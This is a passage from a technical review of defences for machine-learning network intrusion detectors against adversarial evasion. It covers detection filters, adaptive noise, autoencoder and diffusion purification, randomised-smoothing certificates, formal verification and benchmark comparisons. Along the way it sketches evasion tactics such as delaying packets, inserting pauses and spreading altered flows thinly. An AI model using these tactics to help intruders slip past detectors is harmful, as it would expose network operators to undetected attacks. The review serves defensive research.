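Other filters learn to recognise altered traffic from examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* describes an early one, a second classifier trained to recognise how the intrusion detector's internal units respond to adversarial flows. It caught 99% of these flows when the classifier was a random forest or a nearest-neighbour model. That figure means little without a false-positive rate, since a filter that flagged all traffic would catch every adversarial flow. A later design uses a generative adversarial network that can also work backwards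 from a flow to the random numbers that would generate it. This design improved accuracy by 26.46% against PGD but only 11.85% against FGSM.

*TAD* examines in much more detail how well this kind of learning carries over to other attacks. It copies the layers of a trained intrusion detector, adds two new layers, and trains the copy to separate clean flows from altered ones, leaving the original detector unchanged. In a preliminary test with FGSM on NSL-KDD, retraining the copied layers gave a detection rate of about 97%, compared with about 85% when they were frozen. Retraining the original layers worked nearly as well, but it lowered the intrusion detector's F1 score by up to 4.8%.

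Combining several of these filters gained nothing when each was a slightly longer version of the last. TAD also tested the filters on a parallel intrusion detector modelled on Kitsune, in which separate networks examine separate clusters of features. Each network gets its own filter, and Dempster–Shafer combination merges their outputs. The table gives detection rates on NSL-KDD. Half of the test flows were altered, so a filter that labels every flow clean scores 50% by the paper's measure.

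| Filters trained on | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 95.4% | 86.8% | 51.0% |
| PGD | 93.5% | 99.1% | 79.2% | 51.1% |
| DeepFool | 80.8% | 72.3% | 100.0% | 52.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 61.4% | 54.3% | 80.0% | 93.1% |
| All four | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 88.9% |

Filters trained on FGSM recognised PGD, a closely related attack, well but failed completely to detect the Carlini–Wagner attack. The same gap appeared on CIC-IDS2017, where filters trained on FGSM scored 51.1%. On that dataset, however, filters trained only on Carlini–Wagner examples averaged 95.1% across the tests, almost the same as the 95.2% for filters trained on all four attacks. A defender with time to generate only one kind of example should probably choose the attack that is hardest to detect, although the NSL-KDD results show that this doesn't always work.

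Fusing the filters helped this time. After training on all four attacks, the fused system averaged 96.6% on NSL-KDD, compared with 91.6% for the best single filter and 81.7% for a majority vote. Majority voting did worse because many attacks leave some clusters of features almost unchanged, so most of the filters miss the attack and outvote the few that detect it. Dempster–Shafer fusion gives more weight to confident filters.

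TAD also compares its filters with a simpler method, which runs an ordinary detector alongside an adversarially trained one and flags any flow on which they disagree. After training on all four attacks, that method averaged 78.7% on NSL-KDD and 81.7% on CIC-IDS2017, well below TAD. But when FGSM was the only attack used in training, it scored 70.6% against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIC-IDS2017, compared with 51.1% for TAD. TAD's advantage is therefore mainly against attacks it trained on, and the simpler method may be better against new ones.

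The experiments don't show how well TAD would work on a live network. If 96.6% is accuracy on balanced data, as the 50% floor implies, the false-positive rate could be anything from 0 to about 7%. The attacks altered features directly, by at most 10%, and left out features such as protocol and service. They also targeted only the intrusion detector, because TAD assumes an attacker who knows the detector but not the defence. The paper's justification is that there is no consensus on the best defence, so an attacker couldn't easily guess which one is in use. That is reasonable for an outsider, but it means the filters were never tested against an attack designed to get past them.

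### Separating what an intruder can change

An intruder controls only some features of a flow, and a filter can use this. Debicha (2023), in *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, developed a defence against altered botnet traffic that fuses several small neural networks, each with its own group of features. The features are grouped by whether an attacker can modify them. The attack used to test the defence is more realistic than those in the TAD experiments because, when it changes a modifiable feature, it also updates the features that depend on it to keep the row consistent.

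In the three-feature flood, such a division gives one network only the packet rate. If the attacker has to keep that rate at 0.6, the network gets the same input whether or not the flow has been altered, so it can still recognise a flood but can't identify the alteration. A network that examines packet size and duration might detect unusual padding, but an attacker can choose padding that looks ordinary. The fused decision is strongest when the fixed features still suggest an intrusion while the modifiable ones suggest normal traffic, and weakest when the attacker controls every feature that distinguishes the intrusion.

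*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* uses one feature per network, the extreme case of this idea, and reports that its fused filter raised detection rates by more than 20% over an undefended baseline. Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer fusion gave nearly the same results, so the choice of rule seems to matter much less there than it did for TAD's majority vote. A network with a single input can't detect an impossible combination of values that may each be ordinary alone, such as a packet count, duration and packet rate that don't agree.

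Debicha also studied filters that reject examples transferred from another model. Filters are probably best suited to these examples, because the attacker built them without access to either the filter or the detector. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* also focuses on transferred attacks. However, an attacker who suspects that the target has a filter can add one to the substitute system and look for examples that get past both the substitute filter and the substitute detector. The real filter then protects against these examples only if the substitute filter imitates it poorly.

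### Looking across many flows

A defender can also look for attacks by examining traffic in bulk. Grosse and colleagues used a two-sample test, which checks whether two groups of inputs are likely to come from the same distribution. A defender would compare recent traffic with a sample known to be clean. Because the result applies to the whole group, it can show that something is wrong but not which flows were altered.

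An attacker who knows about the test can spread altered flows thinly among normal ones. If one flow in 10,000 is adversarial and the attack shifts a feature by 0.4 standard deviations, the average over 10,000 flows shifts by 0.00004 standard deviations. Chance alone typically moves that average by about 0.01, or 250 times as much. A test that compares more than averages would do better, but spreading out the altered flows weakens it too. Statistical tests are therefore better suited to catching attackers who act quickly, for example by sending many altered flows within a few minutes.

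Attackers who rely on queries are often in a hurry, and TIKI-TAKA looks for their repeated queries. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, from December 2025, proposes Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP), which is also meant to mislead attackers. AFP is designed to counter the silent probing described earlier, in which an intruder infers how the detector works from indirect signs such as response times.

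AFP first records what the features and the system's response time and processor use normally look like. It then watches for a sudden change in those system measurements. When it finds one, it works out which traffic features have moved furthest from their usual values and adds random noise to them before classification. The noise for feature i is uniform between −εᵢ and εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε_base + α δᵢ

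Here δᵢ measures how far the feature has moved, and α sets how strongly AFP reacts. For example, the detector might receive a packet size of 600 bytes as 603. This should make the attacker's feedback unreliable, and the more the attacker concentrates on one feature, the noisier the feedback gets.

In this design, the attacker sees only how the system reacts to the noisy features, so noise too small to change the detector's decisions leaves the attacker with nearly the same feedback as before. Noise large enough to change those decisions also causes mistakes.

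The experiments seem to bear this out. They used a random forest rather than a neural network, trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and three black-box attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy without AFP | Accuracy with AFP | Malicious flows caught without AFP | Malicious flows caught with AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transferred examples | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Search for the decision boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

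AFP made the detector miss more intrusions in all three cases, although the paper presents the rise in accuracy as a success. Of the 1,314,720 test flows, 143,849 were malicious, so a system that labelled everything benign would be 89.06% accurate. Under silent probing, the detector with AFP had exactly that accuracy, because it caught 3% of malicious flows and labelled almost everything benign. Without AFP, the transferred examples mostly caused false alarms rather than missed intrusions. AFP reduced the false alarms, but about a third of benign flows still caused one, and the detector missed more than half of the intrusions.

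The boundary results come from only 100 flows and contradict each other. At 90% accuracy, the detector could have missed at most ten intrusions, but if it caught only 1% of them, it must have missed far more than ten.

AFP's other headline result is 99.3% accuracy when it activates selectively. In that experiment it altered 100 of the 1.3 million flows, and the detector's accuracy and recall matched those of the undefended detector without any attack. This shows that AFP does no harm when it is almost never active, but not whether it protects against attacks. The paper also didn't test an attacker who knows about AFP and repeats each probe several times to average out the noise.

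### Rebuilding a flow from learned patterns

An autoencoder compresses a flow and then rebuilds it. The compressed version keeps only the main patterns in the training data, so unusual details tend to be lost. A denoising autoencoder learns to remove corruption by training on corrupted flows, with the originals as the target output. The system can clean traffic by passing the rebuilt flow to the detector, and can also catch attacks by raising an alarm when the rebuilt flow differs too much from the input.

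Suppose a simple cleaner has learned from training traffic that, on standardised features, mean packet size is usually −1/3 times the packet rate and duration is 2/3 times the packet rate. It keeps the packet rate and rebuilds the other two features from it. The table shows the effect on five flows given to the three-feature detector, which raises an alarm when the logit is positive.

| Flow | Features (rate, size, duration) | Logit | Features after cleaning | Logit after cleaning |
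|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flood | (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) | 1.1 | (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) | 1.1 |
| Flood with its rate fixed, ε = 0.8 | (0.6, 0.6, −0.4) | −0.1 | (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) | 1.1 |
| Flood with all features altered, ε = 0.4 | (0.2, 0.2, 0) | −0.3 | (0.2, −0.07, 0.13) | 0.03 |
| Intrusion with very small packets | (0.1, −1.5, 0.1) | 1.25 | (0.1, −0.03, 0.07) | −0.23 |
| Fast, benign download | (0.6, 1.5, 0.4) | −0.6 | (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) | 1.1 |

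Cleaning works perfectly on the flood whose rate is fixed, because the attacker altered only the features that the cleaner rebuilds. With cleaning, the detector also narrowly catches the flood with all features altered. But the fourth flow is an ordinary, unaltered intrusion whose only suspicious feature is its small packet size. The cleaner treats that size as corruption and replaces it with a typical one, so the detector misses the intrusion. In the last row, the same process makes a harmless download look like a flood.

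Any cleaner risks erasing signs of a real intrusion, because it has no independent way to distinguish them from an attacker's alterations. This is especially likely if the cleaner is trained only on benign traffic, since it learns to make every flow look benign. A cleaner also trained on malicious traffic can preserve the patterns of known intrusions, but it may still erase those of new ones.

In the example, an attacker can also adapt to the cleaner. The cleaned system depends on the packet rate alone, with a logit of 2.67 times the rate minus 0.5. An attacker who knows this can ignore packet size and duration and lower the rate by just over 0.41. Without the cleaner, evasion required an ε of about 0.31. The cleaner still helps against an informed attacker, but much less than the second row suggests, unless the intrusion itself depends on the packet rate.

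### Autoencoders in front of the detector and inside it

Hashemi and Keller (2020) built a detector on this principle in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. The detector, RePO ("reconstruction from partial observation"), hides some of a flow's features and uses a denoising autoencoder to rebuild the whole flow from the rest. It treats badly rebuilt traffic as suspicious, so it detects intrusions itself instead of cleaning flows for another classifier. Hashemi and Keller report that RePO improved the detection of malicious traffic by up to 29% on unaltered traffic and up to 45% on adversarially altered traffic, compared with other recent anomaly detectors.

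Hiding features makes an attacker's task harder in a way that plain compression doesn't. An alteration has no effect on the rebuilt flow when the altered feature is hidden, and when it is visible, the values rebuilt from it may clash with the rest of the flow. An attacker who knows about RePO has to find changes that remain consistent whichever features are hidden, and can search for them by averaging the attack's gradient over many random choices of hidden features. Domain constraints should make that search harder. Part of RePO's advantage under attack is probably due to better detection in general, since it was also ahead on unaltered traffic.

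*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense* describes TND, which uses a hashing method that groups similar flows to find likely adversarial examples, then passes only those through a denoising autoencoder before classification. Most flows skip the autoencoder, which limits the damage that cleaning does to ordinary traffic. However, an attacker who gets past the first stage also avoids the cleaning. TND can also mistake benign traffic for adversarial traffic, and someone has to adjust its threshold by hand when the network's traffic changes.

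A defender can also place an autoencoder between two layers of a trained detector, where it rebuilds the values passing between those layers instead of the flow's original features. The layers on either side keep their weights, so the classifier needs no retraining. This position suits traffic because raw flow features mix categories, counts and times on very different scales, whereas the values inside a network are all ordinary numbers. However, the earlier layers may already have amplified the alteration, and they may have made two different flows impossible to tell apart.

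A detector with an inter-layer autoencoder is one deeper network, and a white-box attacker can use PGD to compute gradients through all of it. If the autoencoder was trained on values produced by attacks on the original detector, it handles those attacks best. Its results against them are weak evidence of how well it would withstand PGD run on the combined network, which is the obvious test and takes hardly any extra work.

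### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model cleans a flow by adding random noise and then removing it in many small steps. It learns to remove noise from training data whose original is known. Merzouk and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, tested this on two intrusion datasets against five attacks. They found settings that made the detector considerably more robust with little effect on its normal performance. They also examined how the amount of noise and the number of steps interact.

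The amount of noise is the crucial choice. In the standard formulation, the noisy version of a flow x is

√a · x + √(1 − a) · z

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a lies between 0 and 1. A smaller a means more noise. If an attack changes the flow by a total Euclidean length of L, the ratio of the remaining change to the noise is L√(a/(1 − a)). When this ratio is well below 1, the noise largely hides the alteration.

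With a = 0.5, the ratio equals L. An attack that moves three features by 0.4 each has a length of 0.69, so the noise hides much of it. The same attack on 80 features has a length of 3.6 and remains clearly visible. Reducing the ratio for the 80-feature attack to about 0.8 requires a = 0.05, which shrinks the flow's own values to 22% of their original size and adds noise almost as large as the usual variation between flows. The model then has to rebuild most of the flow from what is typical, which again risks erasing an intrusion.

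A good diffusion model can do better than this calculation suggests because it also learns how features relate. If an attack raises throughput without changing packet rate or packet size, the model can detect the mismatch and correct the throughput value. But an attack that satisfies domain constraints keeps these relations intact, so the model has much less to correct. Experiments with impossible flows are therefore likely to overstate how well purification works on real traffic, just as they overstate how easily an attacker can evade an undefended detector.

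Purification is harder to test against an informed attacker than an autoencoder is, because its random noise and many denoising steps can both obscure the gradient. A sound test would need the remedies described earlier for randomised and very deep defences.

Image research gives some reason for caution about all of these cleaners. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* circumvented PixelDefend, and Hyperprior collapsed in *Keep It Real*. Traffic might be easier to clean than images, because the attacker can't alter every feature and the cleaner can rebuild the others from those that stay fixed. Testing this would require an attack that alters only the features an intruder controls, keeps the features consistent, and includes the cleaner in its calculations.

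## Can robustness be proved?

Testing a detector with attacks can reveal a weakness, but it can't rule out a better attack. A certificate can rule out some attacks by guaranteeing that no alteration smaller than a stated size, the certified radius, changes the label the detector gives to a particular flow. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every alteration within the radius.

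For a linear detector, the radius is the distance from the flow to the decision boundary, which is the logit divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. For the example flow, this is 1.1/√5.25, or 0.48. Any alteration shorter than 0.48 therefore leaves the flow labelled malicious. A deep network has no simple formula for the radius, so researchers use either randomised smoothing or formal verification.

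### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work builds on. The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the flow and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature.
2. Run the detector on each copy.
3. Return the most common label.
4. Use the vote counts to calculate the radius.

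If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B, the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. In practice, the system sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The system issues no certificate if p_A is one half or less.

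With σ = 0.4, about 88.5% of the example flow's noisy copies are classified as malicious. Φ⁻¹(0.885) is 1.2, so the radius is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, which matches the exact distance. A real system has to estimate the percentage from a sample, so it uses a lower confidence bound. If 8,850 of 10,000 copies are classified as malicious, the true share is at least 87.5% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.46. If the system runs only 100 copies and 88 are classified as malicious, the bound drops to about 75% and the radius to 0.27.

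The number of copies also limits the radius the system can prove. At 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote proves a radius of 1.5σ with 100 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000. The proof is statistical, so a certificate has a small chance (here 0.1%) of being wrong.

The formula comes from the worst detector that could have produced the observed vote. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with two classes, this detector is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of length L lowers the winning share on that detector to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ), which stays above one half as long as L is less than R. Every other detector with the same vote keeps at least this share, so the proof does not depend on the network's layers.

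The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so the network has no guarantee when run alone. Smoothing changes the prediction rule, but it usually requires changing the training data too. A network trained only on clean flows may misclassify most of the noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on data with Gaussian noise at the same σ used for prediction. Smoothing therefore combines a change in architecture with a change in training, and an experiment that compares it with an ordinary detector measures the combined effect of both.

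More noise allows larger radii but makes the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly, including 49% with a radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified 44% correctly, including 12% with a radius of at least 3.

An attacker may also be able to force a close vote, which makes the system abstain instead of returning a label. An intrusion detector needs a rule for such flows. If it lets them through, the attacker has succeeded without changing the label to "benign".

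### Shaping the noise to the features

Adding the same amount of noise to every pixel makes sense for images, because all pixels measure the same thing on the same scale. Flow features measure different things, and even when they are standardised, the detector may be much more sensitive to some than to others.

*BARS* (boundary-adaptive randomised smoothing; Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives each feature its own amount of noise. It first adjusts the relative amounts so that the noisy copies gather near the decision boundary, then changes the overall scale until the average certified radius stops growing.

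On the three-feature detector, a defender might add less noise to the packet rate, which has the largest weight, and more to the duration, which has the smallest. The table shows how far each feature can move while the other two stay the same.

| Feature | Equal noise (σ) | Guaranteed change | Shaped noise (σ) | Guaranteed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet rate | 0.4 | 0.48 (24/s) | 0.2 | 0.32 (16/s) |
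| Mean packet size | 0.4 | 0.48 (144 bytes) | 0.4 | 0.64 (191 bytes) |
| Duration | 0.4 | 0.48 (2.4 s) | 0.8 | 1.27 (6.4 s) |

The shaped certificate suits a flood that has to keep its packet rate. If the attacker changes packet size and duration by 0.4 each, the combined change has a Euclidean length of 0.57, which is outside the equal-noise radius but inside the shaped region. The detector catches this flow with either type of noise, but detection is guaranteed only with shaped noise.

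BARS reports the average of the guaranteed changes as its radius, which favours BARS in comparisons with other methods. In the example, the average rises by 54%, from 0.48 to 0.74, even though the guarantee for the packet rate shrinks by a third. The features also can't all move by their guaranteed amounts at once, because the region is an ellipsoid rather than a box.

### The results for BARS

Kai Wang and colleagues tested BARS on Kitsune, on ACID (a network that sorts traffic into known classes), and on CADE, which looks for traffic unlike any class in its training data. The ACID and CADE data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They compared BARS with plain smoothing and several methods from the CROWN family, which calculate bounds on a network's output. The table gives the average radius and includes two versions of BARS that differ in the shape of the noise distribution.

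| Method | Kitsune, Mirai data | Time for 1,000 Kitsune inputs | ACID, botnet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 0.281 | 194 s | Not applicable |
| β-CROWN | 0.290 | 10,055 s | Not applicable |
| Plain smoothing | 0.195 | 13 s | 0.342 |
| BARS, Gaussian noise | 0.341 | 14 s | 0.407 |
| BARS, other noise shapes | 0.421 | 20 s | 0.511 |
| The same, with the exact Gaussian function | 0.164 | 186 s | 0.205 |

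The CROWN methods could not handle ACID because it uses sine-based activation functions. BARS works with any network and was about 500 times faster than β-CROWN on Kitsune. However, BARS needed 10,000 noisy copies of each input to certify it and took 20 seconds per 1,000 inputs on a graphics card, which is still only about 50 packets a second.

The last row casts doubt on the headline results. To save time, BARS replaces the Gaussian distribution function with an approximation, and the paper presents the resulting larger radii as a tighter guarantee. With the exact function, the version with other noise shapes did worse than plain smoothing on Kitsune and ACID, though better on CADE. The approximation is harmless if it is only used to shape the noise, but if it is also used to convert votes into radii, it makes the radii too large. A unanimous vote of 10,000 copies would then seem to prove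 a radius of more than 4σ instead of 3.2σ. The Gaussian version of BARS is the safer evidence that shaping the noise helps.

The Kitsune certificates also don't address evasion. BARS doesn't certify inputs that Kitsune or CADE classifies as unfamiliar, on the grounds that these lie far from the boundary. Kitsune treats everything unfamiliar as malicious, so its radii measure only how much benign traffic can vary without causing an alarm.

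BARS also chooses separate noise for each traffic class, but its proof assumes that the noise stays the same when an attacker alters the traffic. If a working system chose the noise based on the detector's initial label, an attacker who changed that label would also change the noise, and the guarantee would no longer follow from the proof.

Another experiment retrained ACID on noisy copies of FTP password-guessing traffic and attacked it in feature space, changing each feature by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD's success rate fell from 100% to 40% with BARS noise and to 48% with equal noise. An attack based on a generative network still succeeded 85% of the time against the BARS version. This is consistent with the certificates, because the average certified radius for that class was 0.15 and the attack could change every feature by more than that. The paper doesn't report whether the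 attacks were adapted to the defence or whether the altered flows were valid traffic.

### What MARS adds

*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also uses the gradient of the vote, which measures how quickly the winning share changes as the flow's features change. The gradient can rule out the worst-case detector in Cohen's proof, which allows a larger certified radius. It can't enlarge the radius for a linear detector, because that detector is the worst case. *MARS* also weights the radius by each feature's sensitivity, and can use Laplacian or uniform noise to certify robustness under other measures of distance.

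Huang and colleagues compared MARS with BARS and two smoothing methods designed for images, using ACID, CADE and three datasets built from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Each certificate again took 10,000 noisy copies, and each prediction took 100. They report that MARS's certified radius was 12.23% larger than BARS's, averaged over nine results. One of those results, for SSH password guessing on one dataset, was a 93.66% gain. The other eight gains average about 2%, and five of them are below 0.25%. A defender who already uses BARS should therefore expect little improvement on most traffic.

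The other headline figure, 7.17% better detection than BARS under evasion, comes from botnet traffic alone. The attack was PGD on ACID, with 20 steps and a budget of 0.2 per feature. MARS's advantage over BARS was 1.7% when PGD's budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, and 10.11% under an attack that tends to alter fewer features. Under that last attack, MARS beat the undefended detector by 10.01%, slightly less than it beat BARS, so BARS seems to have given no protection. Huang and colleagues describe no domain constraints and no attack that averages its gradient over the noise, as an adaptive attack on smoothing should.

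ACID was most sensitive to the time between packets and least sensitive to the lengths of packets sent by the client. This is awkward for the defender because an intruder can easily delay packets.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a certificate is too cautious. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy (the share of flows classified correctly with a large enough certified radius) by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to using only 200 noisy copies per certificate, which probably contributed. But the attack may also have been weak, because it used examples transferred from boosted trees, which have no useful gradient for PGD. The two measures also have different denominators, because only certified accuracy includes flows that the system misclassified without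 an attack.

### Proving a rule about traffic

Formal verification treats the network as a set of equations and searches for an input that breaks a stated rule. A ReLU network is linear once each unit is fixed as active or inactive. A complete verifier either rules out every combination of these states or returns a counterexample. Unlike smoothing, it leaves no statistical chance of error, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, reports that later tools extended the approach to larger networks by calculating bounds and splitting only the undecided cases.

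The rule can also set limits on the features instead of a radius around a known flow. Suppose a defender wants the three-feature detector to flag every flow with at least 125 packets per second, an average packet size of at most 560 bytes and a duration of at least 10 seconds. After standardisation, these limits are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The lowest possible logit for such a flow is 2(0.5) − 0.2 + 0.5(0) − 0.5 = 0.3, so the detector flags all of them, however different they are from the training data.

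In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to real detectors using the Marabou verifier. They argue that distance is a poor basis for guarantees about intrusions, since two attacks with the same purpose can have very different flow statistics. One of their rules covers scans by nmap, a tool that looks for open ports. It requires the detector to flag any flow that follows the previous one closely enough and whose first three packets are close in size to those of a standard scan.

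Before adversarial training, the network satisfied none of the nmap rules, even after the researchers narrowed the limits. They then used PGD to find flows that broke the rules and added them to the training data. After training on these flows, the network satisfied the nmap specification. Verification therefore measured the benefit of adversarial training. Smoothing similarly depends on training with noise.

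Writing useful rules took considerable work. A rule that allowed every combination of directions for ten packets would have needed 1,024 checks. Flood and colleagues cut this to 16 by covering four common combinations, which account for about 60% of the malicious training data. Some rules needed more than 40 rounds of revision, often because the verifier had found a flow that couldn't exist. Flood and colleagues also kept the networks simple and avoided features that depend heavily on one another, such as averages.

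Their verified models generalised 40% better than a comparable unverified model, although the additional training data may explain this as well as the proofs do. The verifier's counterexamples also showed that delaying packets was the most effective way to evade their models, which agrees with MARS's finding about gaps between packets.

### Where the guarantee stops

A small change to a flow's packets can greatly change its features. Suppose the intruder in the example sends the whole flood as before, waits eight seconds, and sends one more packet. The flow now lasts 20 seconds and averages 78 packets per second, although the server still received 130 per second during the flood. The logit drops to −0.18, and the detector labels the flow benign. The change has length 1.9, about four times the certified radius, and it also takes the flow outside the rule about packet rates. Earlier examples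 treated the measured rate as fixed because the flood depends on it, but a pause lowers the average without slowing the flood.

In *CertTA* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by considering attackers who insert dummy packets as well as pad and delay existing ones. Inserting a packet is a discrete change, so a limit on how far each number moves doesn't describe it well. Yan and colleagues compared their certificates with plain smoothing, BARS and RS-Del. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that adding or deleting parts of an input needs a different kind of certificate from theirs.

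How a certificate measures distance also matters. If an attack changes every feature by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 0.48 protects against changes below 0.28 per feature when there are three features, but only below 0.05 when there are 80. Comparing a certified radius directly with the ε of an FGSM or PGD experiment therefore makes the certificate look much stronger than it is.

Finally, a stable label can be wrong. A detector that labels all traffic benign has an infinite true radius because its output never changes. Certified accuracy excludes such errors by counting only correct labels, but an operator can't calculate it for live traffic whose true label is unknown. The operator also sees only the flow that arrives. If an intruder has already moved an attack well past the decision boundary, the system may certify the altered flow as benign with a large radius.

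## Which kind of defence does better under the same attack?

Most papers test one kind of defence on their own choice of data and attacks, so their scores can't be used to tell whether adversarial training or a change of architecture works better. Two projects come closer to a direct comparison. TabularBench attacks five network designs, each with and without adversarial training, and TIKI-TAKA applies voting, adversarial training and query detection to the same detectors. Neither tests input cleaning or a certified prediction rule.

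### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The detectors should be trained on the same data and use the same features. Otherwise, the result mixes the effect of the defence with the effects of other differences between the detectors, as happened when elShehaby and Matrawy compared a shallow 30-feature network with adversarially trained deep networks.

The defences should also face the same attacker, with equal knowledge, queries and computing time, the same domain constraints, and an equal perturbation budget on the same feature scale. The attacker should be free to adapt its algorithm to each defence. If only one detector has a filter in front, for example, an attack that ignores the filter gives that detector an easier test.

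Researchers tend to spend more effort tuning their own method, which can skew the comparison. If a team tries 50 settings for its new ensemble and only one for adversarial training, part of the ensemble's lead may come from picking the best of 50. The team should try the same number of settings for each method, then retrain the chosen version of each several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

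Finally, the detectors should raise false alarms at the same rate, which researchers easily overlook. In the earlier training example, the three-feature detector caught the altered flow mainly because its bias had risen, and the higher bias also caused a false alarm on a benign flow. A test using only malicious flows would show the improvement but not the false alarm.

### TabularBench's attack and botnet task

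In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) trained over 200 networks on five tasks: credit scoring, survival in intensive care, malware, phishing and botnet detection. They left out filters and other defences that don't involve adversarial training, arguing that adaptive attacks have defeated them all. This claim is stronger than NIST's position, which counts randomised smoothing and formal verification as resilient alongside adversarial training.

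The botnet task uses features that Chernikova and Oprea computed from the CTU captures. Each row has 756 features, mostly packet counts, durations and byte counts for commonly used ports, and the attacker may change 432 of them. The altered row must satisfy 360 constraints. For instance, the attacker can't reduce the number of connections, and packets can't exceed 1,500 bytes.

The benchmark's attack, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), has two parts:

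- CAPGD is a version of PGD that takes ten steps. It adds a penalty for broken constraints to its objective, repairs the row as it goes, and shortens its steps when progress stalls.
- MOEVA is a genetic search, which needs no gradient. It keeps a population of 200 altered rows, combines them into 100 new ones, and retains the best for the next round. A row does well if it misleads the network, stays close to the original and breaks few constraints. The search runs for 100 rounds.

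The genetic search makes CAA a much better test than FGSM or PGD alone, because a network can't resist it just by masking its gradient. The budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5. If the features ran from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one of them by half its range, or all 432 by about 0.024 each.

Simonetto and colleagues describe the five designs as architectures, although two of them differ from a plain network largely in how they train:

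- TabTransformer uses a transformer to represent categories in the light of the row's other categories.
- TabNet examines the row in several steps and chooses which features to use at each.
- STG has gates that learn to switch features on or off.
- RLN learns how strongly to penalise each weight, which sets most of the weights close to zero.
- VIME first learns from unlabelled data, partly by filling in missing values.

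### Botnet results

The benchmark's "accuracy" covers only malicious rows, so it is recall. CAA attacks rows that the network already catches, and any altered row that breaks a constraint counts as a failed attack. The published figures imply that the test set contained 407 botnet rows, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points is one row. Precision and recall also imply the number of false alarms among the roughly 54,600 benign rows. The table lists results for ordinary training first, then adversarial training.

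| Design | Recall without an attack | Recall under CAA | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3%, 95.3% | 95.3%, 95.3% | 7, 7 |
| RLN | 97.8%, 97.3% | 94.1%, 97.1% | 88, 42 |
| VIME | 95.1%, 95.1% | 40.8%, 94.0% | 1, 1 |
| STG | 95.3%, 95.1% | 95.3%, 95.1% | 7, 3 |
| TabNet | 96.0%, 0.2% | 0.0%, 0.2% | 17, 1 |

With ordinary training, all five designs caught at least 95% of unaltered botnet rows, but their recall under attack ranged from 0% to 95.3%. Adversarial training restored VIME's recall under attack and roughly halved RLN's false alarms. TabTransformer and STG already withstood the attack without it.

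TabNet's 0.2% is a failure on ordinary traffic. After adversarial training, it raised two alarms on the test set, one of them correct. However, its AUC was still 0.978, so it usually gave botnet rows higher scores than benign ones. The scores had probably simply fallen below the cut-off, so a lower cut-off might have restored much of the recall. The appendix includes five more adversarially trained TabNets, each trained with a different kind of synthetic data. All five had AUCs of at least 0.976, yet three caught almost nothing and two flagged nearly everything. The experiments therefore don't show how robust an adversarially trained TabNet would be with a sensible cut-off.

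CAA could succeed within the constraints, since it evaded TabNet every time and VIME more than half the time. TabTransformer and STG resisted it completely, but that result is harder to interpret. With ordinary training, each caught 388 botnet rows and raised seven false alarms. Twelve of the 60 botnet models match those figures after rounding, and all twelve kept at least 94.9% recall under attack.

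One of the twelve is a TabNet given ordinary training on a mix of real rows and synthetic rows generated by TableGAN. Without the synthetic rows, the same design scored 0% under CAA. Plausibly, all twelve models learned much the same simple rule, using features that the attacker can't change or can't change enough. If so, the designs differed mainly in whether they happened to learn that rule, and results on this task are weak evidence of which architecture is more robust in general.

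The experiments also don't show how often each design would learn the rule if retrained. Simonetto and colleagues repeated each test with five random seeds, but every model's clean result was identical in all five runs, so they presumably reran the attack on the same trained network. Dyrmishi and colleagues used adversarial training to raise a plain network's robust accuracy on the Neris botnet from 0% to 100%, so a defender may be able to reach the same result either way. But the two studies' attack budgets may not be on the same scale.

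Recall under attack is a poor way to rank these models. Six of the 60 scored 100% by flagging almost every row. In a 2024 snapshot of the benchmark's public leaderboard, the top STG model kept 98.3% recall under CAA, but it flagged about 57% of benign traffic and only 1.3% of its alarms were correct. The ordinary STG model, which raised seven false alarms, ranked fifth among the STG models.

### The same designs on phishing

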